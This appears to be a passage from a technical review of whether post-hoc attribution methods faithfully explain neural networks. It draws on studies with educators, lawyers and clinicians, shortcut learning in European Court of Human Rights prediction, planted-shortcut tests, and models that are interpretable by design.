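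High agreement doesn't establish faithfulness either. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree because they use nearly the same calculation, so they are likely to share flaws. Methods with different calculations can also share an error. On Hao's hand-built automaton LSTM, for example, LRP and gradient times input agreed but were both wrong.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition. But fit with intuition measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithfully it describes the network. A hospital that followed this advice would tend to choose whichever method made its network seem to reason most like a doctor.

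### Different answers or different questions

Two methods can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. For the fraud alarm that either of two events can trigger, occlusion gives each event a score of zero because removing only one changes nothing, but the Shapley value splits the credit between them. Gradients differ from both because they measure the effect of small changes in the input.

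The main families of methods in the electrocardiogram study differ in this way, and the researchers accept that a low correlation between two families does not prove that either is wrong. An analyst who wants to know whether an alarm would have sounded without a certain login should use occlusion, even if other methods give different results. The analyst should choose the question before looking at the maps. Otherwise, they can pick the map that looks best and then find a question to suit it.

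This defence doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, so they estimate the same quantity. Yet their rankings were almost unrelated on the transformer, and $\tau$ was at most 0.40 on the LSTM with text pairs. At least one of them must often have ranked the words badly. Most doctors and fraud analysts also see a single map labelled "importance", with no explanation of what it measures.

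### Educators choosing between explanations

If methods disagree, a domain expert might be able to tell which one is right. Swamy and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 26 university educators in technical subjects, five in pilot interviews and 21 in the main study. They gave each of the 21 short descriptions of two courses and asked them to imagine teaching one. Ten saw a programming course taught once with classroom sessions and once entirely online. The other eleven saw two online courses with different numbers of quizzes.

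The educators first chose the two features that they thought best indicated success and the two that best indicated failure. For each course, they then saw three unlabelled charts and said which one they agreed with most. One chart came from LIME and another from SHAP. The researchers falsified the third by taking the output of a counterfactual method and switching features from signs of passing to signs of failing. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

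| Course | LIME | SHAP | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with classroom sessions | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 12 |

Educators chose the falsified chart 40% of the time for the online programming course and 45% of the time for numerical analysis. Over all four courses, they chose it 12 times out of 42 (29%), only slightly less often than the one third expected by chance.

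Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistency, but it follows largely from the totals in the table. In the second group, SHAP got the most votes for one course and none for the other, so at most two of the eleven people could have chosen the same method twice. The educators also did not know which method had produced which chart, and the researchers changed the order between courses. The educators could therefore judge only the content of a chart, and a method may describe one network well and another badly.

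The educators also agreed with each other more than the study's summary suggests. Eight of ten preferred SHAP for the first course, and nine of eleven preferred LIME for the last. The majority's preferred method changed between courses. This would make sense if educators share ideas about what makes students succeed and choose whichever chart fits those ideas.

Swamy and colleagues similarly suggest that people trusted the explanations that matched their prior beliefs. Their measurement gives this limited support, since the features that educators had picked at the start matched the chart they later chose in only 26% of cases. The researchers do not say how often a match would occur by chance, and four features can capture only a small part of what someone believes about teaching.

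Two details of the study make the result harder to interpret. First, nobody knew whether LIME or SHAP was correct, and the two sometimes disagreed about whether a feature pointed to passing or failing. Reversing a feature's direction in the third chart could therefore occasionally have made it right. Second, the paper's data show more quizzes per video in numerical analysis (9.1) than in geomatics (3.9), but according to its account of the interviews, educators heard the opposite. If so, they compared the charts with a false description of the courses.

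Even so, 18 of the 21 educators suggested at least one way to improve a course after seeing features whose importance differed between the two courses. Many proposed spreading the problems more evenly or reordering the material. No comparison group saw invented features, so this doesn't show that the lists were accurate. Experienced teachers may be able to find a use for almost any list of plausible indicators.

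### Lawyers marking the same judgments

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two experts in international human rights law to mark the evidence themselves, whereas the educators had reacted to charts that someone else had made. The experts read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They predicted the outcome for each article of the human rights convention that the applicant accused the state of violating, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. The resulting dataset, RaVE, contains 76 pairs of rationales.

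Kappa between the two lawyers averaged 0.24. It ranged from −0.03 to 0.56 across the 76 pairs and was above 0.4 for only 13 of them. The first lawyer marked an average of 485 words per pair and the second marked 373, out of about 2,760 words in a case.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from the task rather than from differences in legal opinion. The court's database often leaves out secondary accusations, so the researchers had to add them by hand. Agreement was much lower for these, with a mean kappa of about 0.09. It was also low, at about 0.15, for the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, and the lawyers said they needed to know which part was at issue. They also agreed less on cases with longer descriptions of the facts. More precise instructions could probably reduce all these problems.

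Agreement between experts is a realistic standard for judging an explanation. Xu and colleagues computed integrated gradients for six networks that encode passages with a transformer and combine them with a GRU. Kappa between these explanations and the first lawyer was about 0.12, and with the second it was just under 0.10. These scores are far below the perfect score of 1, but they are almost half the 0.24 that the lawyers reached with each other.

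An explanation that marked only the passages both lawyers chose would overlap with each lawyer more than the lawyers overlap with each other, so the lawyers' overlap isn't a strict upper limit for an explanation. But a researcher with marks from only one expert cannot calculate either figure, and most of the expert comparisons of explanations for time series rely on one set of marks.

### Judging passages instead of marking them

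In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a transformer to predict whether the same court would find a violation, with an F1 score of 0.77. For ten cases, one expert marked the facts that supported a violation, and two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages. MaRC learns a mask over the text, much as Dynamask does for time series. ISR scores the words in seven ways, one of them random, and keeps the selection that changes the network's output most. A second expert then read only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

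The passages from ISR failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and those from MaRC did so in seven. The second expert found the human passages far more sufficient. The human passages were also longer and fewer, with 91 in total compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC.

The main complaint was that the automatic passages were unreadable. Many were fragments such as "sold the" or strings of dates, often cut off just before the important fact. The experiment therefore provides less evidence than the paper's title implies about whether the network's reasons differed from the lawyers'. A fragment may come from the middle of a paragraph that the first expert also marked, and the paper does not report how often this happened. Showing the whole sentence around each fragment would have made the comparison fairer.

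In an earlier phase, four legal experts judged single passages after working through twelve pilot decisions and refining their guidelines together. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.73 for passages from MaRC and 0.53 for those from ISR, much higher than the 0.24 in RaVE. The measures and tasks differ, though. The experts rejected more than 90% of the passages, and it is probably easier to agree that a given fragment is useless than to choose the same words from several pages of facts.

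### Language models as substitute judges

The study cost thousands of euros for only ten cases, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. Three models judged the same 30 sets of passages, ten from each source. One version of the prompt contained only instructions, and another also included the expert's verdicts on four other cases. The table gives each model's kappa with the expert.

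| Model | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, four examples | Supportive, no examples | Supportive, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

Even the best value, 0.40, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Examples helped Gemma but made Llama worse. Namazov and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough for this purpose. But the models all date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones are now available, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

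When the researchers rewrote the expert's comments in formal language and gave them to the models as examples, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with the expert. A hospital that used two language models to check explanations and found that they nearly always agreed could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Keeping the minority's marks

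When several people mark the same text, researchers usually keep what the majority marked and discard the rest. Suppose five doctors all mark falling blood pressure as a reason for a high predicted risk, two of them also mark rising creatinine, and nobody marks potassium. Under a majority vote, an explanation that highlights creatinine loses as many points as one that highlights potassium. A graded rationale instead records the share of doctors who marked each reason, which is 1 for blood pressure, 0.4 for creatinine and 0 for potassium.

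In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied graded rationales for hate speech in about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each and 7,000 Portuguese comments with two. Agreement on the marked words, again measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese. Two annotators labelled one English post about immigration "hate speech" and marked mainly words about immigrants and political groups. The third labelled it "offensive" and also marked "idiot". A majority vote would delete that word, although it helps explain why the third annotator chose a different label.

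The researchers trained transformers to match their attention to the human marks while learning the labels, so these explanations are part of the model's training and not post-hoc. Some networks learned from majority votes and others from graded labels and rationales. With one of the two training methods, graded targets improved the match with the human marks in English, from 0.75 to 0.80 on the area under the precision-recall curve. In Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more, the match fell from 0.83 to 0.81. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

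Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded representations generally do better, but their results support this more clearly for labels than for explanations. With the same training method, graded targets brought the predicted labels closer to the full distribution of human opinion in both languages. Their graded measure for explanations, the precision-recall curve, uses continuous model scores but still treats each word as either relevant or irrelevant based on the human marks. A fully graded test would also give an explanation partial credit for a word that one annotator in three had marked.

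### When several reasons are valid

Experts may mark different evidence because more than one set of facts justifies the same conclusion. If a patient in shock has both low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, one doctor may mark the first and another the second, and each may consider the other's choice reasonable. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that if two words in a text together create a contradiction, there may be no correct answer to which matters more.

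Experts can also agree on the evidence but disagree about what follows from it. Xu and colleagues report that the two lawyers' marks overlapped more when they predicted different outcomes (mean kappa 0.34) than when they predicted the same outcome (0.23). The lawyers explained that they might have selected the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, the paper also says that the researchers coded matching predictions as 1 and differing ones as 0. If that description is correct, the marks overlapped more when the lawyers predicted the same outcome, which is the opposite of the reported finding.

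Experts' marks can differ because some marks are careless or some instructions are unclear, so not every difference is a valid perspective. Researchers could investigate by asking each expert to judge the other's marks. If both experts accept each other's marks, an explanation that matches either expert should get full credit. If one rejects the other's marks, the researchers need to find out why before they average the two. Xu and colleagues' lawyers could have done this for their 76 pairs, which would have shown how much of the low agreement was real disagreement about the law.

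## What a mismatch between expert and explanation shows

Suppose a doctor marks falling blood pressure as the reason an intensive-care patient is likely to die, while an explanation attributes the network's prediction to creatinine. There are four possible reasons for the mismatch:

- The network relies on creatinine and hardly uses blood pressure.
- The network relies on blood pressure, but the explanation misreports this.
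- The doctor is wrong, or has marked only part of the valid evidence.
- The data contain a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label without any real connection to it. For example, staff may have ordered creatinine tests more often for patients they were already worried about.

Several of these can be true at once, since a network usually learns a shortcut if the data contain one. The hospital still needs to know which ones apply, because retraining the network won't help if the explanation method is at fault.

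Even an experienced doctor can describe their own medical reasoning inaccurately. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites psychological research showing that people may lack direct insight into what shaped their judgements. In one experiment, people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly changed. The evidence a doctor marks may therefore justify a conclusion well on medical grounds without being what led the doctor to it.

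### Why agreement is ambiguous too

An illustration with invented numbers shows how little agreement can reveal. Let the probability that the network uses blood pressure be $u = 0.6$, and let the probability that the explanation is faithful be $f = 0.7$, independently of what the network uses. A faithful explanation marks blood pressure exactly when the network uses it. An unfaithful one marks it with probability $q = 0.5$, whatever the network uses. The probability that the explanation agrees with the doctor is then

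$$P(\text{agree}) = fu + (1-f)q = 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57$$

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after the hospital has seen the agreement:

$$P(\text{uses} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{u\,[f + (1-f)q]}{P(\text{agree})} = \frac{0.51}{0.57} = 0.89$$

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{fu}{P(\text{agree})} = \frac{0.42}{0.57} = 0.74$$

Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that the network uses blood pressure, but it barely changes the probability that the explanation is faithful. The table also shows the results for a mismatch and for a method whose unfaithful explanations mark the doctor's feature 90% of the time.

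| Probability that | Before | After agreement | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network uses blood pressure ($q = 0.5$) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| the explanation is faithful ($q = 0.5$) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| the network uses blood pressure ($q = 0.9$) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| the explanation is faithful ($q = 0.9$) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

With $q = 0.9$, agreement lowers the explanation's credibility and a mismatch raises it. An unfaithful explanation would almost certainly have marked blood pressure, so one that doesn't is probably faithful. Agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if $u > q$, that is, if the network is more likely to use the expert's feature than an unfaithful explanation is to mark it.

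A method that favours the tall parts of a heartbeat, for example, could realistically have a high $q$. Real explanations can be partly right, which this all-or-nothing example leaves out. A hospital doesn't know $u$ or $f$, but it can estimate $q$ by experiment.

### Attributions with the wrong sign

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, trained a language model to predict deaths in intensive care and to write out the evidence for each outcome. For comparison, they applied integrated gradients to the transformer STraTS and discussed two patients in detail.

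For a patient who survived, integrated gradients marked a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15 as evidence for death and a bicarbonate level of 19 as evidence for survival. Medical knowledge suggests the opposite, because 15 is the top of the scale and means full consciousness, while low bicarbonate can indicate too much acid in the blood. For a patient who died, the method marked a very high white cell count and very high urea nitrogen as evidence for survival.

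The doctors are unlikely to be wrong about the coma score, so the error is probably in STraTS or the explanation. Integrated gradients multiplies the difference between the reading and its baseline by the average slope of the predicted risk along the path between them. The highest possible coma score is 15, so if the predicted risk never rose with the score, a score of 15 could not count towards death for any baseline on the scale. Either the risk rose with the score somewhere along the path, or the baseline was not a real score. An empty input that represents "not measured" would be such a baseline, and the attribution would then mix the effect of the value with the effect of having measured it.

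The bicarbonate result may come from the choice of baseline rather than an error in the network. A level of 19 is low for a patient but well above zero, so with a baseline of zero it would count as favourable even if the network had correctly learned that low bicarbonate is dangerous. A zero baseline can't explain the other patient's results, though, because a white cell count of 23.3 is also far above zero and should have counted towards death. The researchers do not state which baseline they used.

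Jang and colleagues could have tested STraTS by changing the coma score from 15 to 8 and rerunning the model. If the predicted risk rose, STraTS would be treating a high score as favourable, and the attribution would be misleading. If the risk fell, STraTS would have learned a reversed relationship for this patient, and the next step would be to look for the cause in the training data. They did run a deletion test, but only on their own model. Removing the measurements cited in that model's written reasons changed its predictions far more than removing the same number at random.

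Clinicians' ratings cannot settle the question either. Two clinicians rated the medical correctness of the explanations for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. The integrated gradients attributions, written out as text, averaged 3.43, compared with 4.35 for the new model's reasons. But if STraTS had learned a reversed relationship, a faithful account of it would deserve a low rating for medical correctness. Explanations by GPT-5.1 had the highest average, 4.60, even though GPT-5.1 predicted deaths less accurately than STraTS did. The two clinicians' correctness ratings also hardly agreed (intraclass correlation 0.11), partly because one of them gave the top score to 87.5% of the explanations.

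### Shortcuts in human-rights cases

Research on the European Court of Human Rights has gone further towards finding the cause of a mismatch. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to predict which articles of the human rights convention an applicant had accused a state of violating, and to select the paragraphs that justified the prediction. A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. If the expert marked ten paragraphs, for example, the score was the share of the transformer's top ten that were among them. The best transformer scored 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for a random selection.

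Chalkidis and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the networks. When they examined the selections, they found that references to medical examinations led the networks to predict an accusation of torture or ill-treatment even without concrete evidence of it. However, the expert marked every relevant paragraph, and the researchers acknowledge that only some of these would often have been enough to justify the accusation. A network that selected five of ten marked paragraphs and nothing else would score only 50%.

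Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, looked for shortcuts directly. One of their tasks was to predict whether the court had found any violation. Of about 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were complaints that the court had rejected as inadmissible, which the dataset counted as "no violation". Almost all of their texts began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In other cases, this information was in a section that the dataset left out. The word "represented" therefore predicted the outcome, although it had no legal bearing on it. Paragraph numbers also predicted the outcome, because they were lower in the inadmissible cases.

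To find such shortcuts, the researchers trained small decision trees on words and short phrases, collected the words the trees used, and trained new trees without them. A legal expert then labeled each collected word as legally relevant or irrelevant, which took much less time than marking whole judgments.

Two interventions confirmed that the neural networks used these shortcuts. When the researchers removed paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original network's F1 score fell from 81 to 51. Inserting the word "represented" into a case with a violation reversed the prediction.

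They then retrained the network, which uses a transformer to encode passages and a GRU to combine them. Besides removing the paragraph numbers, they added helper networks that tried to recover each remaining shortcut $k$ from the main network's internal representation. The shortcuts were the accused state, the length of the text and the irrelevant words. The helpers minimised their own errors $L_k$, while the main network minimised

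$$L_{\text{class}} - \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

The main network therefore had to classify well while making the shortcuts hard to recover. The weights $\lambda_k$ set how strongly each shortcut counted. The table uses the same kind of score as before to show how often the paragraphs that integrated gradients ranked highest matched the experts' marks.

| Network | Any violation | Articles the applicant cited | Articles the court found violated |
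|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28.2% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Original | 29.7% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| Also trained against the other shortcuts | 34.5% | 44.8% | 46.0% |

The experts' marks and the attribution method stayed the same, so the original network's reliance on shortcuts probably caused part of the mismatch. F1 scores changed by less than two points, so the network hardly needed these shortcuts to predict well. The marks for the last two columns came from the 2021 dataset and predate the search for shortcuts, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect an expert's preference for networks that don't use words that expert had rejected.

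Retraining may also have changed how well integrated gradients worked. In the retrained network, attributions spread over longer passages instead of concentrating on single words. Each paragraph's score is the sum of its squared word scores, so a single word with a very high attribution can push its paragraph to the top of the ranking. A more even spread could therefore change the ranking by itself.

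Most of the mismatch remained. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network had come to rely on other shortcuts, which are harder to find. That is plausible, but the attribution method may also have misidentified what the network relied on, and a single expert's marks are an uncertain standard. The two lawyers who later marked cases from the same court agreed poorly with each other.

### Tests that separate the causes

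A mismatch is easier to interpret if researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

| Change | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The disputed input | Whether the network uses it |
| The training data, by planting a shortcut | How often the explanation method is wrong |
| The trained weights, by using an untrained network | How much agreement arises without any learning |
| The training procedure, to remove a suspected shortcut | Whether the shortcut caused the mismatch |

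Changing the disputed input is the most direct test for a network already in use. Replacing it with realistic values avoids some of the problems of deleting it. "Represented" is an ordinary word in these judgments, so inserting it probably disturbed the network less than a gap would have. In the patient's case, the hospital could replace the creatinine values with a stable patient's and see whether the predicted risk falls.

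If it does, the network uses creatinine, but the doctor may still have overlooked valid evidence. The hospital could test the network on patients from a ward that measures creatinine on a fixed schedule. If its accuracy dropped sharply there, the network had probably relied on when staff ordered the test. If its accuracy held up, the network more likely relied on the creatinine level itself.

#### Planted shortcuts

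Planting a shortcut in the data shows how reliable the explanation method is. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for two text classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer. They inserted artificial words into copies of real examples and let those words determine the label. In one version, the label depended on which of two words came first. They also put one of the two words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the word alone would not indicate the label.

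They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. On texts in which only the shortcut determined the label, the LSTMs were right 99.95% of the time on average, while networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. So the LSTMs trained with the shortcut must have used the inserted words, since no other words could have helped. This answers much of the objection that a network may ignore a planted signal. Some of the most popular versions of the explanation methods still did poorly, even on simple shortcuts, and details such as the baseline could make a significant difference.

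That experiment measured how often a method misses a shortcut that the network uses. A method can also indicate a shortcut that the network does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for this with convolutional image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the tagged class, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% switched.

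They produced attribution maps for both kinds of network on tagged images and compared each one with a map that marked only the tag. Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| Method | Bone age: uses tag | Bone age: ignores tag | Dog breeds: uses tag | Dog breeds: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
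| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog breeds, the maps looked almost the same whether or not the network used the tag. The gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. This means $q$ from the probability example is high, so an expert who sees the tag highlighted has little reason to conclude that the network relies on it. Integrated gradients distinguished the two kinds of network better on the X-rays, so $q$ depends on the task as well as the method.

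The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of the networks that relied on a shortcut was 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Participants clearly rejected such networks only if they had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut. This suggests that an expert needs a specific suspicion to test, which the decision trees provided in the court study. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues caution that their 2022 results may not apply to time series.

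#### An untrained network as a control

A hospital can estimate $q$ for its own data by explaining a network with random weights. It would check how well the untrained network's explanations match the doctor's marks, which the weight-randomisation test does not do. If the overlap were 0.33 for the trained network and 0.30 for the untrained one, almost none of the trained network's agreement with the doctor would be due to what it had learned.

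This control is especially useful for recurrent networks. Gradients often fade with distance in an untrained LSTM, so its attribution map may concentrate on the last few hours. Doctors also often mark the last few hours, because a dying patient's condition usually changes most then. The map and the doctors' marks could therefore agree even if the network had learned no medicine. The control would give only a rough estimate of $q$, because a method may fail differently on a trained network. Showing the expert a falsified explanation, as was done with educators, complements this control by testing whether the expert would accept a wrong one.

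### Models that are readable by design

Some researchers want to avoid misreporting by using models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for such models. In her view, a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

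RETAIN, a recurrent model for medical records from 2016, is a well-known attempt. Recurrent networks calculate a weight $\alpha_t$ for each visit and a vector of weights $\beta_t$ for the information recorded in it. The contribution of variable $d$ at visit $t$ to the class score is

$$\alpha_t\, W\,(\beta_t \odot e_d)\, x_{t,d}$$

where $e_d$ is a learned vector for the variable and $W$ holds the output weights. Apart from a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the score. But RETAIN also calculates $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the patient's data. A blood pressure reading that reduces the weight of another visit changes the prediction without getting credit for it. The signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs has the same blind spot.

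Prototype networks classify a case by its similarity to typical examples, which an expert can inspect. For time series, these examples may be short segments called shapelets. An expert can follow the comparison only if the network measures similarity the way the expert does. If the network compares internal representations, the representations of two heartbeats that look alike to a cardiologist may be far apart. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, add that researchers have mainly validated shapelet models on regularly sampled signals and that the models' readability is hard to measure objectively.

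GARLIC is an intensive-care model that combines a GRU with attention. It calculates each reading's importance from the attention weights, which apply partly to the GRU's hidden states. The hidden state at hour 40 also contains information from earlier hours, but the importance formula doesn't trace what the GRU carried forward. The researchers therefore still had to test the explanations by removing inputs. Predictions were better with the half of the readings that GARLIC ranked highest than with a random half, and worst with the half it ranked lowest.

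Building the explanation into the network did not make it completely faithful in the 2021 court study either. The classifier received only the selected paragraphs, but the network had mixed information between paragraphs before selecting them. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that information from the discarded paragraphs probably reached the classifier.

The dispute over attention weights is about the same problem. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction, and concluded that the original weights could not be taken as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that a network calculates its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand does not produce a network that could have come from training. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first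 one false. When they trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different weights, the new weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier.

The reply shows that attention weights can contain useful information, but not that they fully explain a prediction. Santosh and colleagues cite researchers who consider attribution methods better suited to explanation, and they used integrated gradients even though their network had attention layers.

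Building explanations into a model may reduce its accuracy only slightly. In the comparison by Jang and colleagues, GARLIC averaged an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.549 over five datasets, while GRU-D, a recurrent network without built-in explanations, averaged 0.555.

A readable model can still learn a shortcut, and its users may still disagree with it for good or bad reasons. The decision trees in the 2022 court study were fully readable, and the best came close to the accuracy of the neural networks. They had also learned to use words such as "represented", but the legal expert could see this in a list of words without first deciding whether to trust an explanation method.
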